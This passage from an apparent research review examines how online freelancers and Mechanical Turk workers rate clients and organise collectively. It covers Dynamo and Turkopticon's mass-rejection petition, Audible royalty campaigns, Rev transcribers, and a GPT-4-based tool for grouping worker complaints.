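An undated study, *Employee Online Reviews and Corporate Wage Theft*, comes closer to the problem of clients who don't pay. Using 3.2 million Glassdoor reviews from 2008 to 2021, it finds that companies withheld less of the pay and breaks they owed after employees complained about it in reviews. The drop was larger where managers faced less personal liability for withholding pay, which suggests that reviews can partly substitute for legal penalties. However, employees may complain most when a company is at its worst, so some of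 these companies might have improved anyway. The employees also had a legal right to the money, so a review could warn a company that a lawsuit might follow. Workers on Mechanical Turk had no such claim against clients who rejected good work.

*What's the Inside Scoop* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2020) reports that job seekers on Glassdoor found negative reviews more helpful than positive ones, but negative reviews were relatively scarce. People who wrote them were more likely to hide their job title or location, particularly if they still worked for the company or if it was small, and readers found reviews without these details less helpful. Clients on freelance marketplaces usually know who wrote a review, so freelancers there may withhold the most useful warnings.

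Requiring or paying people to write reviews may reduce bias in ratings. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues report that people with strong opinions are more likely to volunteer a review, and that rewards can bring in people with moderate ones. Glassdoor limits how many reviews visitors can read until they write one. Sockin and Sojourner note that visitors who reached this limit gave their employers lower average ratings than other reviewers did. Purely voluntary ratings may therefore make employers look better than they are.

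### Marketplaces and other microtask sites

No one appears to have directly replicated the three Mechanical Turk studies, and Amazon has since closed the site. The problem they examined persists on Prolific, another website where clients hire people for short tasks. According to *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), which reports an experiment there, rejected work goes unpaid and lowers a worker's approval rating, and workers worry about the damage. The results from Mechanical Turk are most likely to hold on sites like Prolific, where many strangers work for the same client and can warn one another.

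There is much less evidence about marketplaces. Benson and colleagues noted that clients and freelancers rated each other on Upwork, but that researchers there had not focused on clients' reputations. Average scores rose over time on the marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied and on four others. If freelancers' scores for clients have also risen, they may reveal little.

Freelancers may learn more from how a client has rated other people than from the client's own score. On the marketplace in that study, they could read the feedback a client had given to earlier freelancers. A client who gives two stars to freelancers who get five from everyone else is likely to be hard to please.

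Freelancers who set their own prices can also charge badly rated clients more, which workers on Mechanical Turk could not do. A designer who thinks there is a 7 per cent chance that a client won't pay can bid $107.50 for a $100 job and expect to receive about $100 on average. A client with bad ratings would then pay more even if plenty of people still applied. This works only if other applicants also read the ratings and raise their prices, which is doubtful when 63 people want the job.

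Protection against non-payment, such as the guarantee on some hourly contracts, makes ratings less necessary. But in the test with real clients on Mechanical Turk, most of the loss came from tasks that took longer than the reward suggested. A payment guarantee doesn't help a designer who agrees to $200 for a logo and then spends an extra ten hours on changes the client didn't mention. Freelancers who had worked for that client could have warned the designer, if the ratings form asked about unpaid changes and they were willing to answer honestly.

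## Why scattered freelancers find it hard to act together

A freelancer can warn strangers about a bad client in a few minutes. Changing a platform's rules takes far more work, and if the effort succeeds, everyone on the platform benefits whether or not they helped. Economists call it free riding when people benefit from a joint effort without contributing to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that free riding can stop a large group from acting even when all its members want the same thing.

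### What one freelancer gains by helping

Suppose a rule change is worth $50 to each of 1,000 freelancers, or $50,000 in total. One of them could give up $20 in earnings to spend two hours campaigning for it, raising the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the group would gain 0.1 per cent of $50,000, or $50, so the work is worth doing. But the helper's own share of that gain is 5 cents, which leaves them $19.95 worse off. If all 1,000 freelancers care only about money, nobody campaigns.

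The helper would break even only by raising the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which may be possible in a group of five but hardly in a group of 1,000. Someone with an unusually large stake might also do the work, but in this example the change would have to be worth $20,000 to them. Very small contributions are easier to get. At $10 an hour, 5 cents pays for 18 seconds, which is long enough to click a button in support of a campaign but not to write its demands. Olson's best-known remedy was to offer members something that non-members can't have, as unions do with insurance or legal advice.

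### Rivals, borders and fear of losing an account

Online freelancers also compete for work with the people they would be helping. If ten designers agree to refuse logo jobs below $200, an eleventh can take all of those jobs. *Workers of the Internet unite?* (Wood, Lehdonvirta and Graham, 2018) draws on a survey of 658 freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and interviews with 107 in the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. In the survey, 43 per cent felt they were easy to replace and 30 per cent did not. A Kenyan translator told the interviewers that if organised freelancers in Nairobi refused to work for a certain rate, clients would take the work to Nigeria, Gabon or the Philippines.

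Freelancers compete worldwide but mostly talk to people from their own country. In the survey, 58 per cent were in touch with other online workers at least weekly, almost always over the internet. Most of the groups they used were on Facebook and served one occupation or platform in one country. A group for Kenyan transcribers had 39,100 members, enough for a campaign, but it did not include the Filipino transcribers who could take the same jobs.

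Anonymity can help or hinder collective action. On a forum where everyone uses an invented name, people face little embarrassment if they promise to help and then don't. Freelancers on marketplaces tend to use real names and photos, because clients distrust pseudonyms, and they often use the same names in Facebook groups. Other members can then see who helped, but so can the platform. Wood and colleagues worry that Facebook's real-name policy could discourage more radical organising.

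Fear of losing an account can outweigh the other costs of helping. Suppose the helper earns $5,000 a year on the platform and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that campaigning will cost them a year's access. That risk costs $50 on average, which raises the cost of helping from $20 to $70. The group gains only $50, so the two hours are no longer worthwhile even if the members share the cost. This can happen even if the platform never suspends anyone, as long as freelancers think it might.

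### What freelancers say and what they do

In Wood and colleagues' survey, 71 per cent of freelancers were interested in working with others to raise their pay, and only 9 per cent were not. Only 22 per cent wanted to organise a union or workers' association, and 44 per cent did not. Some interviewees expected unions to do nothing for them or to bring higher taxes. Many saw themselves as freelancers or future business owners, and some hired other freelancers to do part of their work. The question about pay also didn't ask anyone to commit time or money, so the 71 per cent figure is better evidence of sympathy than of willingness to help.

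Freelancers did help each other in ways that took little effort. A Kenyan transcriber said a newcomer's question could draw 50 comments, but other interviewees admitted they only listened.

For *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 experienced freelancers in Kenya, mostly around Nairobi, in the first half of 2024, and interviewed 20 of them. Latif asked two yes-or-no questions about whether they had taken part in collective action, and only 21 per cent of the answers were yes. Fewer than a third thought labour organisations were helpful. Yet interviewees described active networks for sharing skills, job leads and encouragement. They had little time for more, averaging 39 hours of paid work a week, 20 hours of unpaid work such as writing proposals, and another 16 hours learning new skills.

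Latif argues that highly rated freelancers have less reason to organise because they can already get better terms. Someone who can turn down bad clients gains little from a rule against them, and has more to lose if the platform suspends their account. Platforms would probably least like to lose these freelancers, so a campaign is weaker without them. The argument is plausible, but Latif did not compare highly rated freelancers with others, and 52 people would be too few for a reliable comparison.

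Upwork freelancers cooperated much more than strangers usually do in an experiment described in *Cooperation in the Gig Economy* (Fulker and Riedl, 2023). In May 2022, the researchers recruited 122 freelancers from 66 countries and told each that they would play a game with another freelancer. Both had to choose A or B without knowing the other's choice. If both chose A, each would get a $1.50 bonus, and if both chose B, each would get 50 cents. If they chose differently, the one who chose B would get $2 and the other nothing. Choosing A therefore costs a player 50 cents whatever the partner does, and gives the partner an extra $1.50. Someone who cares only about their own bonus would choose B, but 85 per cent of the freelancers chose A, compared with about half of the strangers who usually do so in similar experiments.

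Fulker and Riedl suggest that the freelancers favoured one another as members of the same group. Their evidence is mixed, because people who identified strongly with the freelance community were no more likely to choose A, and the experiment had no comparison group whose partners were outsiders. People's expectations of what others would choose were a better predictor. Those who chose A thought on average that 68 per cent of the others would do the same, while those who chose B thought 44 per cent would choose A.

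Freelancers who cooperated in this game can still stay out of campaigns, because cooperating in the game was cheap and put no one's account at risk. The average respondent advertised a rate of $35 an hour, at which 50 cents is less than a minute's pay. The campaign in the earlier example costs the helper $20, or 40 times as much. Each dollar given up in the campaign is worth about $2.50 to others, almost as much as the $3 in the game, but it is spread over 999 people who will probably never know who helped them. Cost may not be the whole explanation, though, because Fulker and Riedl found no sign that freelancers with lower rates, for whom 50 cents was worth more, cooperated less.

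In the game, the freelancers guessed on average that 64 per cent of the others would choose A, which was 21 percentage points too low. Such low expectations do more harm in a campaign. A generous player always helps one partner, but a petition with ten signatures may achieve nothing, so someone who expects few others to sign has little reason to bother. Some freelancers may therefore stay out of campaigns because they underestimate one another.

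### Dynamo

Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015) tried to lower several of these barriers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *We Are Dynamo*, they spent more than a year on workers' forums and talked with over 100 people about the work and the project. Workers already acted together when nobody had reason to object, as when members of one forum raised about $200 to give a struggling family's daughter a Christmas. They found it harder when they had to reach agreement. Forums had a history of feuds, which workers called "mega-drama", and some people feared that Amazon or clients would blacklist them as agitators.

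The team then worked with some of these workers to design Dynamo, a site for joint campaigns. To join, a worker earned a one-time registration code by doing a small task on Mechanical Turk that was open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks. This check, which Amazon later disabled, kept most outsiders away. Dynamo kept no record of which worker had which account, and members took randomly generated names such as excited_iguana so that old forum quarrels would not follow them.

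A member could propose an idea in up to 140 characters, and the others voted for or against it. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. Each idea had its own discussion thread, and campaigns could also use shared drafting pages and signing buttons. The site showed how many people had signed, which could reassure anyone who expected to be alone. In the first six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, including a worker-run rival to Mechanical Turk. Two became active campaigns.

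The larger campaign produced guidelines for academics who used Mechanical Turk for research. It began after a researcher put false reviews on Turkopticon in an experiment of the kind Benson and colleagues ran. A university ethics board had approved the experiment, and workers agreed that such boards did not know enough about the risks to workers. Their 23-page guidelines covered fair pay, privacy and respect for workers' online communities. Members were collecting signatures just over a month after drafting began, and 171 workers and 45 researchers eventually signed.

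Some researchers began to cite the guidelines in their tasks, but nobody measured whether those researchers paid more. Support among workers also leveled off. Wood and colleagues report that 184 workers had signed the guidelines by October 2017, only 13 more than Salehi and colleagues had counted.

The other campaign asked workers to write to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The organisers wanted Bezos and the public to see that workers were not helpless and deserved respect and fair treatment. Workers posted 21 letters on Dynamo, and others may have written privately. One organiser reported getting a personal reply and action on a request. *The Guardian* and other news outlets gave the workers the publicity they wanted. Salehi and colleagues report no change in Amazon's rules, however.

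### Stalling and friction

Salehi and colleagues found that campaigns on Dynamo repeatedly came close to failing in two ways, one of which was a loss of momentum they call "stalling". Weeks after the anger over the false reviews, the guidelines were only half written and few contributions were coming in. One worker then spent 20 hours finishing the first draft, which was $200 of unpaid time at the $10 an hour in the earlier example. Most of the others only signed. The letter campaign had only six letters after several weeks of discussion, and its organiser concluded that nobody was interested.

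"Friction" is criticism that drains a campaign's energy without offering a better plan. One worker attacked the guidelines for explaining how researchers could ask workers to install software, which Amazon's rules forbade. Another feared the letters would attract lawmakers' attention and threaten the whole market. Some critics said they would withdraw their support and tell their forums to do the same, which would have broken up the coalition between forums.

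People who feared criticism did nothing, and the campaign stalled. When somebody made a decision to get it moving again, that could bring more criticism from those who disagreed.

The research team used four methods to keep campaigns going. It set deadlines for arguments so that both sides had a reason to compromise. It also acted without waiting for agreement, but offered to undo what it had done. For example, when nobody had written the section on what to do about researchers who broke the guidelines, the team drafted three template emails. Some workers objected angrily that the wording limited their options, and the team gave way on those points, but work on the section had resumed. The team also looked for early signs of success to share, and restated critics' complaints in neutral terms with a concrete proposal attached.

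The letter campaign recovered when the researchers, with the group's agreement, asked journalists for advice, sent regular updates to everyone who had voted for the idea, and set a deadline for finishing the letters. More letters arrived after the article in *The Guardian*.

These methods come from two campaigns that the researchers helped run, so it is unclear how well they would work for anyone else. Salehi and colleagues stress that workers had to trust the people using the methods, and building that trust took months. The researchers could spend that time partly because studying the campaigns was their job, whereas a freelancer would have lost paid hours.

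### Turkopticon after the volunteers burned out

Turkopticon relied on unpaid work for ten years. Irani writes that, at its peak, 20,000 workers a month used it to write reviews. But Silberman and Irani had earlier counted only about 1,000 reviewers in a typical month, so perhaps 19 in 20 users only read reviews.

The volunteers who maintained the site were burning out. Irani had hoped that sharing reviews would lead workers to organise against the causes of their complaints, but it did not. Amazon benefited from a service that protected workers at no cost to the company, and did little about the problems workers reported.

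In 2019 Irani found grant funding to rebuild the software and hire an organiser. The project invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to workshops, and 40 workers took part. They decided to spend the money on training workers and their allies as organisers, because the workers knew their scattered workforce best. The Employee Rights Center, a worker centre in San Diego, provided mentoring and handled the finances, since it could pay workers more easily than Irani's university could. A committee with members in the United States, the UK and Venezuela took charge, and only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. Sherry Stanley became the first worker to serve as lead organiser.

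Handing over the software was harder. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming, but the site depended on several layers of code that take years to master. Two students then tried to rebuild it with off-the-shelf products, but these were either designed for online shops and publishers or too expensive. The committee finally recruited sympathetic engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, who maintained the site under the workers' direction. It also asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations, explaining that "time organizing is time off the job". The engineers and donors took on some of the work and expense that workers would otherwise have borne, but free riding continued.

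The committee petitioned against mass rejections in its first campaign because a 2020 survey had found overwhelming agreement that they were unfair. It left more divisive questions, such as the right minimum wage, for later. Organisers also helped workers to recover accounts that Amazon had suspended by mistake, answered questions on forums and sent Amazon weekly reports on clients with low approval ratings. This resembles Olson's remedy, because individual help gives people a reason to get involved. But Turkopticon did not reserve the help for members, so workers could use it without contributing.

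In 2024, as more data work moved to other sites, the organisers expanded their efforts to include data workers on all platforms. Irani writes as a founder and fundraiser, and deliberately leaves out details that might put organisers at a disadvantage. Her account gives more detail on how workers took control than on what the new organisation cost or how many people it reached.

### An AI tool for finding common problems

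Imteyaz, Flores-Saviaga and Savage (2024) built *GigSense* to make it quicker to identify shared problems and suggest solutions. The tool collects freelancers' posts from Reddit and one- to three-star reviews of platform apps. OpenAI's GPT-4 summarises the complaints and sorts them into categories such as payment, scams and customer support. Users can see a chart of how many complaints are in each category, then open the original posts. They can also discuss solutions and edit a shared document. GPT-4 offers suggestions too, which appear below those written by people.

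The researchers paid 24 Upwork freelancers to test GigSense. Half used it and the other half used a copy of Dynamo's interface, which listed the same complaints in order of votes. Both groups had to summarise problems, pick out the most harmful ones and propose solutions.

| | GigSense | Copy of Dynamo |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for all the tasks | 170 seconds | 779 seconds |
| Median number of problems identified | 10 | 6 |
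| Median number of solutions proposed | 10 | 6 |
| Average feasibility of solutions, out of 7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 86 | 20 |

Three hired raters judged how feasible the solutions were. The researchers call the difference in feasibility statistically significant but report a p-value of 0.248, far above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A difference this large would normally give a much smaller p-value, so 0.248 may be a misprint.

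A bigger doubt is that participants may have relied heavily on GPT-4's text. They got through ten problems and ten solutions in 170 seconds, or one item every eight or nine seconds, which is too fast for most people to read a complaint and type an answer. If they did rely on it, the test measured the model's output more than what freelancers understood. A usability score of 20 also suggests that the copy of Dynamo was easy to beat.

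In co-design sessions that Imteyaz and colleagues held in 2024, two freelancers said they had asked general-purpose AI tools for help with problems that freelancers share. One found the answers too generic, and the other said the AI had made a simple problem complicated and wasted time. Newer models may do better.

GigSense speeds up a stage that gave Dynamo's members little trouble. They came up with 22 ideas in six months but turned only two into active campaigns, which then stalled over the writing and the arguments. The GigSense test did not include a campaign. Even if a similar tool cut the average time for every part of organising by about 70 per cent, as GigSense did for its stage, the helper's two hours would still cost about $6 for a personal gain of 5 cents, and the risk of losing an account would be the same.

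## Petitions and public pressure on platforms

Freelancers who agree on a problem still need the platform to fix it. Dynamo's members wrote to Jeff Bezos asking mainly for respect, and Amazon did not change its rules. Other groups have asked for specific changes, such as a new way of counting rejections or an end to a deduction from their royalties.

Such a campaign usually begins with a complaint that most freelancers on the site share. Organisers turn it into a request the platform could grant, collect signatures, and try to meet a manager who can approve it. They then have to follow up, sometimes for years, because a company can easily promise to look into a problem and do nothing.

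### What a petition can do

Managers may see complaints only as separate messages to customer support, so a petition with many signatures shows them that the problem is common. A petition can also embarrass a company in front of journalists and clients, and it helps organisers find people who care about the issue, some of whom may later give time or money.

People who sign a petition keep working, so the platform collects the same fees as before. A strike, by contrast, reduces an employer's output every day until it is settled. Signing takes a few seconds, so a signature is also weak evidence that someone would leave the platform.

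A platform has reason to give way when refusing would cost it more than agreeing. Suppose a platform handles $20 million of payments a year and keeps 10 per cent, or $2 million. Freelancers ask it to cut the fee to 9 per cent, which would cost it $200,000 a year. If refusing would lose it 5 per cent of its business, or $100,000 in fees, it would do better to refuse. It would do better to agree only if more than 10 per cent of its business would otherwise leave. If freelancers instead asked for a month's notice of rule changes, and this cost the platform $40,000 a year, the threshold would be 2 per cent.

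These figures assume that nobody replaces the freelancers who leave. On a site where 63 people apply for a typical job, others would take over much of the work and the platform would lose little. Departing clients are harder to replace, because they bring the money. Bad press and possible lawsuits also make it riskier for the platform to refuse a request. But agreeing to one request may encourage others, much as a client who raises one translator's pay can expect the rest to ask for the same.

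### Choosing a complaint about Mechanical Turk

Turkopticon's organisers had chosen to focus on mass rejections after their 2020 survey. An earlier paper, *Taking A HIT* (2016), had also identified rejected work as a major risk, based on 437 comments that workers had posted about Amazon's participation agreement, the contract they accepted to use the site. Workers lost pay because of badly designed tasks, unclear instructions and technical faults as well as dishonest clients. Many responded by avoiding new clients.

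The organisers also collected personal accounts. In a newsletter that Irani reproduces, Sherry Stanley described doing about 80 simple tasks and then stopping to see whether the client would approve them. The client rejected them all. Stanley wrote to the client and to Amazon, but neither replied. Stanley then asked other workers which clients had done this to them and whether Amazon had helped.

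The organisers drew up their demands after consulting several worker forums and some sympathetic clients. Turkopticon's *Turkers demands to Mturk* lists two. The first was that when a client rejected all the work it received, only the first ten rejections a day should count towards a worker's approval rate. The second was that Amazon should work with the forums on other solutions.

The first demand avoided most of Amazon's possible objections. Amazon would not have had to judge anyone's work or make any client pay, and clients could still have rejected any work they chose. The organisers accepted that some workers deserved rejections. They argued that clients would benefit too, especially new ones, whose work would get done faster because workers would have less to fear from them.

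A petition by Eko, a consumer campaign group, asked Amazon to hold clients on Mechanical Turk to US federal work standards, including a minimum wage. That would have changed the price of most tasks on the site. Mankar and colleagues had found that most American workers who took a side opposed a strict minimum.

### What ten rejections a day would have changed

The table shows what would happen to workers with different amounts of experience if a client rejected 100 of their tasks in one day. Each starts with a 99 per cent approval rate.

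| Tasks done before | Rate after 100 rejections | Rate if only 10 count | Approvals needed to return to 95%, all counted | Approvals needed if only 10 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5% | 90% | 1,820 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% | 1,100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |

The cap would have helped the least experienced workers most. A worker with 100 earlier tasks would still have fallen below 95 per cent, but could have recovered in days instead of weeks or months. Workers with 10,000 earlier tasks hardly needed it.

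The cap would have done less for workers who wanted the best jobs. Most clients required a 99 per cent approval rate, according to a 2023 Stanford Social Innovation Review article co-written by the Turkopticon organiser Krystal Kauffman. The worker with 1,000 earlier tasks would have needed another 990 approvals to get back to that rate under the cap, and 9,900 without it.

Amazon could reasonably have objected that the cap would protect careless workers, but it does not appear to have done so in anything the organisers published. If the cap had applied to all rejections, someone with 990 approvals out of 1,000 could have submitted 1,000 random answers in a day and still had an approval rate of 98 per cent. The organisers avoided most of this problem by limiting the cap to clients who rejected every task from every worker, since those rejections give no information about which workers are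 careless.

### Signatures and meetings

Turkopticon's organisers published the petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections* in 2021 on Coworker.org, a non-profit site that helps workers without a union run campaigns. They addressed it to five named people who ran Mechanical Turk. Workers could sign with a first name and the initial of their surname, which gave some protection to anyone afraid of losing an account.

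The petition's page showed more than 1,000 signatures, and Krista Pawloski, another organiser, later spoke of "a few thousand". According to a 2020 study cited in *Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026), 30,000 people used the site in a typical month. If 3,000 workers signed, that would be about a tenth of them. The share of workers who signed was probably lower, because the organisers also invited clients and other supporters to sign.

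Over three years, Amazon's staff exchanged messages with the organisers and met them several times, but never agreed to either demand. At one meeting the organisers brought a worker who could no longer find tasks because a mass rejection had lowered the worker's approval rate so much. Pawloski recalled that Amazon's staff admitted the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records.

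In the earlier example, Amazon risked very little by refusing. Few people outside the site had heard of mass rejections, and signing the petition did not commit anyone to stop working. Irani also notes that Amazon had more would-be workers than it needed and turned some applicants away. If a few hundred people had left in protest, others could have replaced them.

### AI Insights and the 70,000 rejected tasks

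Amazon's position was tested on 19 August 2022, when a client called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 one-click tasks at one cent each. Work was scarce, and some people did hundreds. By then Amazon showed workers the share of submitted tasks each client had approved, which was 99 per cent for AI Insights because it had accepted an earlier batch. Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023) reports that AI Insights rejected all the new tasks almost at once.

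The unpaid wages totaled a little over $700. One worker, who was owed $1.31, wrote that the client could keep the money and that the damage to their rating hurt most. Another had started on the site that day.

Two weeks after the rejections, the organisers published Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, noting that the client had only about 16 days left to reverse them under the site's 30-day limit. Workers wrote to the client and to Amazon, and supportive clients raised the matter on Twitter. Amazon told workers who asked it to step in that it couldn't get involved in disputes between workers and clients, and the deadline passed.

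More than 40 days after the rejections, some workers found that theirs had been overturned. The client's approval figure, which had dropped to 5 per cent, rose to 9 per cent, but the reversals stopped the same day they began. The organisers then asked affected workers to fill in a form. Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers* reports that 35 people did so, with 3,639 tasks between them. Only four of them had any rejections reversed, covering 121 tasks, about 3 per cent of the total. Complaining made no apparent difference. The organisers never learned whether Amazon or the client had made the reversals, but they now knew that rejections could be reversed after the 30-day limit.

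Several Amazon employees told the organisers that the rejections were unfair. The client had made a mistake in setting up its tasks, rejected the results and disappeared. One employee asked whether the organisers knew the client's new name. In March 2023 an engineer promised to look into a possible fix. When the organisers followed up a few weeks later, Amazon replied that it was "not able to make any retroactive changes". It didn't compensate the workers.

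This account comes almost entirely from the organisers, but its central facts are hard to dismiss. The client's public approval figure fell from 99 to 5 per cent, and Amazon's written reply gave no reason for refusing. Paying everyone would have cost $700, so money was not the obstacle. Amazon may have been more concerned about precedent, because if it had overruled one client, workers could have asked it to do the same after every mass rejection.

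The case also shows a weakness in client ratings. Workers accepted the tasks because the client had a good record, but the client ruined that record in a single day and came back under another name. Benson and colleagues' model predicts this behavior from a client who places little value on future work. The ten-a-day cap would have protected workers even when ratings failed, because it did not require knowing in advance which clients were honest.

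Turkopticon was still asking people to sign the petition in April 2023. Amazon had not changed the rule when it closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026.

### Getting suspended accounts back

The same organisers had much more success with individual cases. Pawloski writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an October 2026 article for In These Times, that they helped more than 1,000 workers correct wrongful suspensions.

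Amazon checked for fraud on the assumption that each worker had one account and did not share it. Irani describes a case in which Amazon suspended a mother and son who both worked from home. Because their accounts used the same internet connection, Amazon had taken them for one worker trying to get paid twice for the same study. It restored the accounts after the organisers brought the case to a manager. It also sent the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings, which would have come to $160 for someone working full-time at $2 an hour.

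Restoring an account required only some staff time from Amazon and took nothing away from clients. The organisers found and explained the error, and Amazon could treat each case as an isolated mistake. The cap on rejections, by contrast, would have changed a rule that applied to every client.

For a suspended worker, getting the account back could be worth more than anything in the petition, because they earned nothing while suspended and could also lose access to money already in the account. But casework did not remove the cause of the suspensions. Pawloski writes that unexplained suspensions recurred every few months until the site closed. The figure of 1,000 comes from the organisers, and some of those workers might have got their accounts back without help.

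Petitioning and helping suspended workers may have supported each other. The petition gave the organisers a reason to meet Amazon's staff, and those contacts could help with suspensions. People who got their accounts back had a reason to trust the organisers and sign the next petition. Neither effect has been measured. Irani writes only that the campaigns strengthened relationships among workers and their allies even though Amazon did not meet the demands.

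### Audible and the returned audiobooks

Authors and narrators won more from Audible, Amazon's audiobook company. They produce and sell audiobooks through its platform ACX, where authors can hire narrators for a share of the royalties. They are self-employed, and their income depends on rules the platform sets, though authors sell finished books as well as their time.

Audible encouraged members to return or exchange audiobooks, even ones they had finished, for up to 365 days after buying them. When they did, Audible took back the royalty. Authors saw only their net sales, so most did not know how much they were losing. According to Ross's *Audiblegate*, a reporting error revealed the deductions in October 2020. Susan May, an Australian author, started a Facebook group where authors and narrators could compare their accounts and the replies they got from Audible. The group grew to more than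 2,000 people, and Colleen Cross, an author and former accountant, worked through the royalty calculations.

The Authors Guild, a US organisation for writers, then hosted a letter demanding that Audible stop encouraging these returns and stop charging them to authors. More than 12,000 people had signed by 20 November, and the total later passed 13,000. Thirteen other organisations co-sponsored the letter, including Britain's Society of Authors and the performers' union Equity.

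Audible agreed to part of the demand within weeks. From 1 January 2021 it would deduct royalties only for books returned within seven days, according to Authors Guild's *Sign Our Letter and Tell Audible to Stop Charging Authors for Returns* (2020). Ross adds that Audible further agreed to cut the minimum term for exclusive contracts from seven years to 90 days in February, and to show returns in authors' accounts from March. Publishers Weekly's *Audible Makes Improvements to ACX Terms* (2021) confirms that authors would see the number of returns for each title.

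An author who earned $5 a copy and had ten copies returned, three of them in the first week, would lose $50 under the old rule and $15 under the new one. The actual saving depends on how quickly people returned books, which Audible had not disclosed. The Authors Guild objected that keen listeners can finish a book in seven days. It wanted a limit of about 48 hours, and only for books the buyer had barely played. Ross reports that Audible did not repay past deductions, and that some authors who asked questions had their accounts closed over alleged fraud.

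The campaign had several advantages over the one about mass rejections. Audible had been taking money from people without telling them, which raised the prospect of legal action and made a simple story for *The Guardian* and the publishing press to cover. The writers' organisations already had members, mailing lists and paid staff, who could do much of the work that had exhausted Dynamo's and Turkopticon's volunteers. Authors are also harder to replace than people who label images, because a listener who wants a particular novel will not accept another. Nobody outside Audible knows which of these advantages mattered most, but the Authors Guild says that Audible told it about the change after hearing from it and many authors.

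The number of signatures alone cannot explain the result, because organisations also contributed a great deal to it. A later petition, *Authors for Audible to pay audiobook producers fairly*, by a single audiobook producer, Twamley, attracted 179 supporters, but by then Audible had already dealt with part of the complaint.

Authors who sued Audible over the deductions lost their contract claim. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled that their contract clearly allowed Audible to deduct returns, even if authors had not understood the policy and thought it unfair (Bloomberg Law, *Audible Wins Contract Breach Claim in Lawsuit Brought by Authors*, 2023). Public pressure had therefore won a change that the contract did not require. In June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss a separate lawsuit accusing Audible of monopolising the market (Berg, *Audible Can't Close Book On Audiobook Monopoly Suit*, 2025).

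### Audible's new terms in 2026

Authors had less success in 2026, when Audible changed how it pays them. Lynch (2026), in *ACX and Audible's New Payment Model*, explains the new terms for the Alliance of Independent Authors, one of the organisations behind the earlier letter. Audible used to pay for each book separately, at a headline rate of 40 per cent of the price for authors who sold only through Audible, Amazon and Apple. It now divides each member's monthly payment, after taxes and fees, among all the titles the member listened to that month, in proportion to their list prices. Authors who sell exclusively receive 50 per cent of their title's share.

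Suppose a member's payment is worth $14 after taxes and fees. In one month the member spends a credit on a $20 book and also listens to another $20 title and a $10 one. The first book's share is 20/50 of $14, or $5.60, and its author gets half of that, $2.80. If the member had listened to nothing else, the author would have got $7. With a 40 per cent cut of the whole $14, the author would get $5.60 in either case. The 50 per cent rate helps authors whose listeners stick to one book a month and can hurt those whose listeners play several.

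Authors had until the end of December to accept. From 1 January 2027, Audible would start removing any title whose owner had not enrolled it. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson called the terms "awful", according to Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson calls out Audible's 'awful' new deal for authors* (2026). The Alliance sent Audible a list of questions.

Audible replied on 14 October but did not change the terms. It promised that authors who enrolled later could get withdrawn titles back with their reviews and rankings intact. It also confirmed that authors could enrol without their narrators' consent. Narrators on a royalty share would still be paid, but from the new pot.

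Audible also said that authors already on the new model had earned 26 per cent more in total over their first month or two, and that 64 per cent of them had earned more, which leaves about a third who earned the same or less. These authors had chosen to switch early, so many of them probably expected to gain. Those who waited until the deadline may do worse.

The deadline made it harder for authors to resist together. If everyone refused, Audible would lose part of its catalogue, but an author who refused alone would lose sales and barely affect Audible. In 2020, by contrast, authors could keep selling while they campaigned. The 2026 terms were also public and came with a higher headline rate, so campaigners had no hidden deduction to expose.

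### Rev's transcribers

Customers as well as workers put pressure on the transcription company Rev. In November 2019, Rev cut its minimum pay from 45 to 30 cents per minute of audio, while still charging customers $1. It announced the change on an internal forum that many workers did not read. Joel Moore, who had been with the company for three years, had just signed a new lease based on his earlier earnings, according to Mother Jones' *A Transcriptionist Reveals the Perils of the Gig Economy* (2019).

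Rev's workers took their complaints to journalists, who were also among its customers. Study Hall's *At Rev, a Pattern of Low Pay and Opaque Policies* reports that some writers and editors, including some at *The New Yorker* and *Teen Vogue*, promised to boycott the service until it dealt with the complaints. Because a boycott directly reduces revenue, this pledge could cost Rev more than a petition signed by workers.

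Rev's founder apologised on the workers' forum for making the change abruptly and without emailing people, but defended the new rates. In Rev's *The Full Story*, the founder wrote that pay for the easiest jobs had fallen by up to 33 per cent, pay for harder ones had risen by up to 45 per cent, and average pay had stayed the same. Workers disputed this. One replied that graders, who check other workers' transcripts, were reporting losses of 25 to 40 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *Rev CEO*.

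Both could be right. If easy jobs make up 80 per cent of a transcriber's audio minutes and fall from 45 cents a minute to 30, while the remaining, harder jobs rise from 60 cents to 87, the transcriber's average drops from 48 cents a minute to about 41. Another transcriber's average could rise by as much. Rev's workers had only individual reports. Pooled records could have settled the dispute, as they later did for Uber drivers who wanted to know what share of the fare the company kept.

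A boycott would have had to be large to reverse the cut. On the affected jobs, Rev had 55 cents a minute left after paying the transcriber at the old rate and 70 cents at the new one. Restoring the old rate would have made Rev more money only if it expected the cut to lose it more than 15/70 of those minutes, or about 21 per cent. Rev's other costs push that figure higher. A group of writers and editors could not have made up a fifth of its business, although the bad publicity may have put off other customers.

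Rev does not appear to have restored the 45-cent minimum, but it did concede on a different complaint. Workers had told reporters about transcribing graphic recordings, including accounts of sexual assault, without warning. The company then barred minors from the work, according to The Verge's *Rev bans kids from working as transcribers following reports of disturbing recordings*. Employing only adults would have cost Rev very little, and letting minors do the work would have been hard to defend publicly.

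### Scoring the platforms

Petitions usually deal with one complaint at a time and fade once the organisers run out of energy. Unions and researchers have tried to apply more lasting pressure by scoring platforms the way Turkopticon scored clients.

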